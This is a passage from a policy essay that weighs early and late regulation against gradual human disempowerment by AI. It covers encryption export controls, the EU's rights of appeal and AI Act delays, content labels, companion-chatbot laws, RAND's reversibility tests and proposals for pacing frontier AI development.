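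It is too early to call the law a failure after three months of weak enforcement. The change in what children believe about one another may matter more than the number of accounts. In a 2023 study, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students would have had to be paid about $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks on their own, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university, including themselves, leave. Many used TikTok because other students did. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar problem among companies that replace their staff with AI, since each might prefer that all of them held back. A rule that binds everyone can help in both cases, if the government enforces it.

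Social media resembles AI more closely than CFCs do. It spread quickly, many people enjoy it, and researchers still disagree about the harm. The Australian experience suggests that a late rule has to work against established habits and companies with a lot to lose, but it doesn't show that an earlier rule would have been better designed. In 1998, the United States in effect set a minimum age of 13 through a children's privacy law, which children got around by entering a false date of birth.

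### The encryption rules that governments had to undo

The US government acted early on encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them, and got it wrong. It had long treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. It reasonably worried that foreign governments and criminals could use encryption to hide from its intelligence agencies.

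In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP. It soon spread abroad, and prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted phone calls but let the government get the keys. A researcher found a flaw in it the following year, and few people bought it. Under export controls, American companies sold foreigners web browsers with deliberately weak encryption, and in 1995 a French student broke one such key in eight days with borrowed computers. Foreign firms could sell stronger products. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the controls on publishing source code violated free speech, and in 2000 the government lifted most of the restrictions.

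The rule was still making people less safe 15 years after the government had largely abandoned it. In 2015 researchers discovered that more than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted the weak export-grade keys, and that attackers could trick many browsers into using them. Early rules can therefore become locked in too, and advocates of early action rarely count this as a drawback.

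This case resembles proposals to control who may have powerful AI models, because software is easy to copy and other countries can write their own. It is much less relevant to a rule requiring benefits offices to have some caseworkers keep up their skills. If that rule proved pointless, a ministry could drop it the next day and would have wasted only some wages. The history supports early measures that are cheap, specific and easy to revise, but gives little support to acting quickly in general.

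### The right to appeal

Many proposals in 2026 would let people contest automated decisions about them, which would protect individual agency directly. Since 2018, EU law has given people the right to human intervention in significant decisions that are fully automated, and in 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The woman whose bank refused her a loan would be in a much better position in the EU than in many other places.

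The best evidence on appeals comes from American health insurance. In 2023, private insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme for older people refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment, according to the research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the refusals. Insurers at least partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals that were appealed, but these made up less than 10% of all refusals. People with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so we can't assume that four fifths of the other refusals were wrong too. Still, many mistakes will go uncorrected if each person has to appeal individually.

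The EU's AI Act would help by requiring human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that decide who gets a job or a public benefit. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and toys (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*). This was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026 (European Parliament, *AI Act* timetable). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the law professor Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment postpones the problem without solving it.

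A 16-month delay gives companies modest relief, but a benefits office that loses 15% of its experienced caseworkers a year would lose about a fifth of them in that time. People with less experience of doing the work themselves would then have to provide the human oversight that the law eventually requires.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that appeals can only slow the loss of agency, because they depend on the expertise that is disappearing. In its simulation, institutions pass the point of no return after 15 to 20 years without safeguards and after 25 to 35 years with them. These numbers follow from assumptions about how quickly capacity decays and how hard it is to rebuild, which are the points in dispute. Even if Sahoo is right, an extra decade would matter a good deal to anyone who thinks time to act is running out.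 To go further, Sahoo proposes constitutionally protected budgets for prevention and requiring people to make some decisions slowly and by themselves.

### Labels and chatbot laws

Content provenance is a record of where a picture, recording or text came from, and is meant to protect shared facts. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has required AI systems already on the market before August to label their output with marks that software can detect. The European Commission had proposed waiting until February 2027, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. Systems released since August had to comply immediately.

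Marks work only if someone displays them. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with provenance data to eight social media platforms, and only one told users that it wasn't real. Labels can also mislead. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2024 that people trusted headlines less when a label said AI had written them, even if the headlines were true or a person had written them. Provenance data is more promising as a way to prove that something is real. If the phone that recorded the benefits office manager had digitally signed the file, she would have found it harder to dismiss the recording as a fake.

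Companion-chatbot laws address social ties. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts and to disclose in certain circumstances that the chatbot isn't human. California also requires companies to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

The suicide provisions respond to a serious harm with identifiable victims. The evidence for the reminders is weaker, because most people already know they are talking to software. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery made people less willing to apologise, to about the same degree whether they thought it came from a person or an AI. A law that addressed flattery or artificial warmth would fit the experiments better but be much harder to write. Neither state's law affects the caseworker who asks ChatGPT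 a question instead of asking a colleague, which may be how most people lose a little contact with others.

### RAND's recommendations

Moon and Boudreaux propose minimum levels of human participation in important decisions, with different thresholds for areas such as government, the military and critical infrastructure. They also want organisations to track who takes part over time, and to test whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to. These measures address collective agency and are among the few that specifically target gradual loss.

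A participation threshold is easy to satisfy on paper. A ministry could require a caseworker to approve every decision without giving her the time or freedom to disagree. In 2022 the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. A threshold would need to come with evidence that the people involved sometimes change the outcome.

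The reversibility test seems the better idea because it is hard to fake. Once a year, a benefits office could switch off its software for a week and process its usual claims by hand. If the work went a third as fast as usual, the office would lose two thirds of that week's output, or about 1.3% of the year's. It would learn how large a backlog it would face without the software, who could still do the work and which records were missing. Moon and Boudreaux offer no evidence that such tests preserve skills, and a week a year is probably too little practice. But with such a test, the Fogbank programme's staff would have discovered their problem while the people who knew the process were still around.

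### What the Elon experts want

Some of the experts in the Elon canvassing want to give the public direct control. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Institutions Must Lead Now in Building Up Human Resilience*, Antoine Vergne calls for citizens' assemblies with binding rights to decide how AI is deployed. Taiwan's experience with online scams suggests that assemblies can produce workable rules. But governments can disregard proposals that aren't binding. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate assembly "without filter", but his government dropped or weakened many of them.

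Vergne also wants the public to share in the wealth from AI, through cooperatives or a basic income. This would cushion the loss of wages but wouldn't necessarily protect people's influence. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly share of its oil fund's earnings since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half to help close a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. Alaskans still had jobs and votes, so they could live with the cut and contest it at the next election. People with no other income would be far more vulnerable to such a cut, which is a good argument for Davidson's idea of giving people money to invest instead.

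Fernando Barrio adds that countries with weak institutions will experience automation as "imposed, imported and difficult to refuse". A right of appeal does little without working courts, and a ministry that buys a foreign system may be unable to change it. The experts' proposals would therefore be harder to carry out in these countries, even though the need there is greater.

### Do rules for the most advanced models help?

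Much of the political attention in 2026 has gone to frontier models, the most capable AI systems. On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, but they didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI responded that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it (statement reproduced by the blogger Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

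The letter is an example of preserving option value, because its signatories want the ability to slow down in place before they know whether they will need it. But they have in mind a moment when AI starts to improve itself very quickly, and gradual erosion may never produce one.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation with five elements (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*): risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most advanced models. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model in its own AI research. Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days.

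In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the effect of waiting periods with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In their estimates, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the same group, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

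A four-month delay in frontier AI development would do almost nothing about slow erosion. A new rule for benefits offices might take three years to put into practice, and existing AI can already replace much of their work. Even if frontier development stopped completely, companies and governments could keep adopting the models they have. A complete halt could still help prevent gradual disempowerment, which depends on systems that don't exist yet.

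Frontier rules could also cover more risks. Anthropic's June proposal for mandatory testing covers biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI and AI-accelerated AI development (Quartz, 2026). The section on societal resilience in Anthropic's framework (2026) covers biological and cyber attacks, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by resilience. Neither list includes people's loss of judgement or influence. Moon and Boudreaux recommend evaluations of this, such as whether a system shapes which options people see. Amodei's evaluators could run these evaluations, because they would already have access to the models and perhaps to usage data. But they would learn little about what happens inside a benefits office, so somebody would still have to check there.

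Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) reports in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the newly elected Congress want strict rules but would have to get them past a president who prefers light regulation. Londono welcomes this as an opportunity for a limited law.

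Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, argue that Congress, rather than the states, must regulate AI because it is so central to national security and foreign relations. This argument is strong for models that could help someone build a weapon, but much weaker for teenagers' companion chatbots or software that decides benefit claims. States run many of the offices that handle such claims and have passed the main companion-chatbot laws, and if one state's rule turns out badly, other states can learn from it before copying it.
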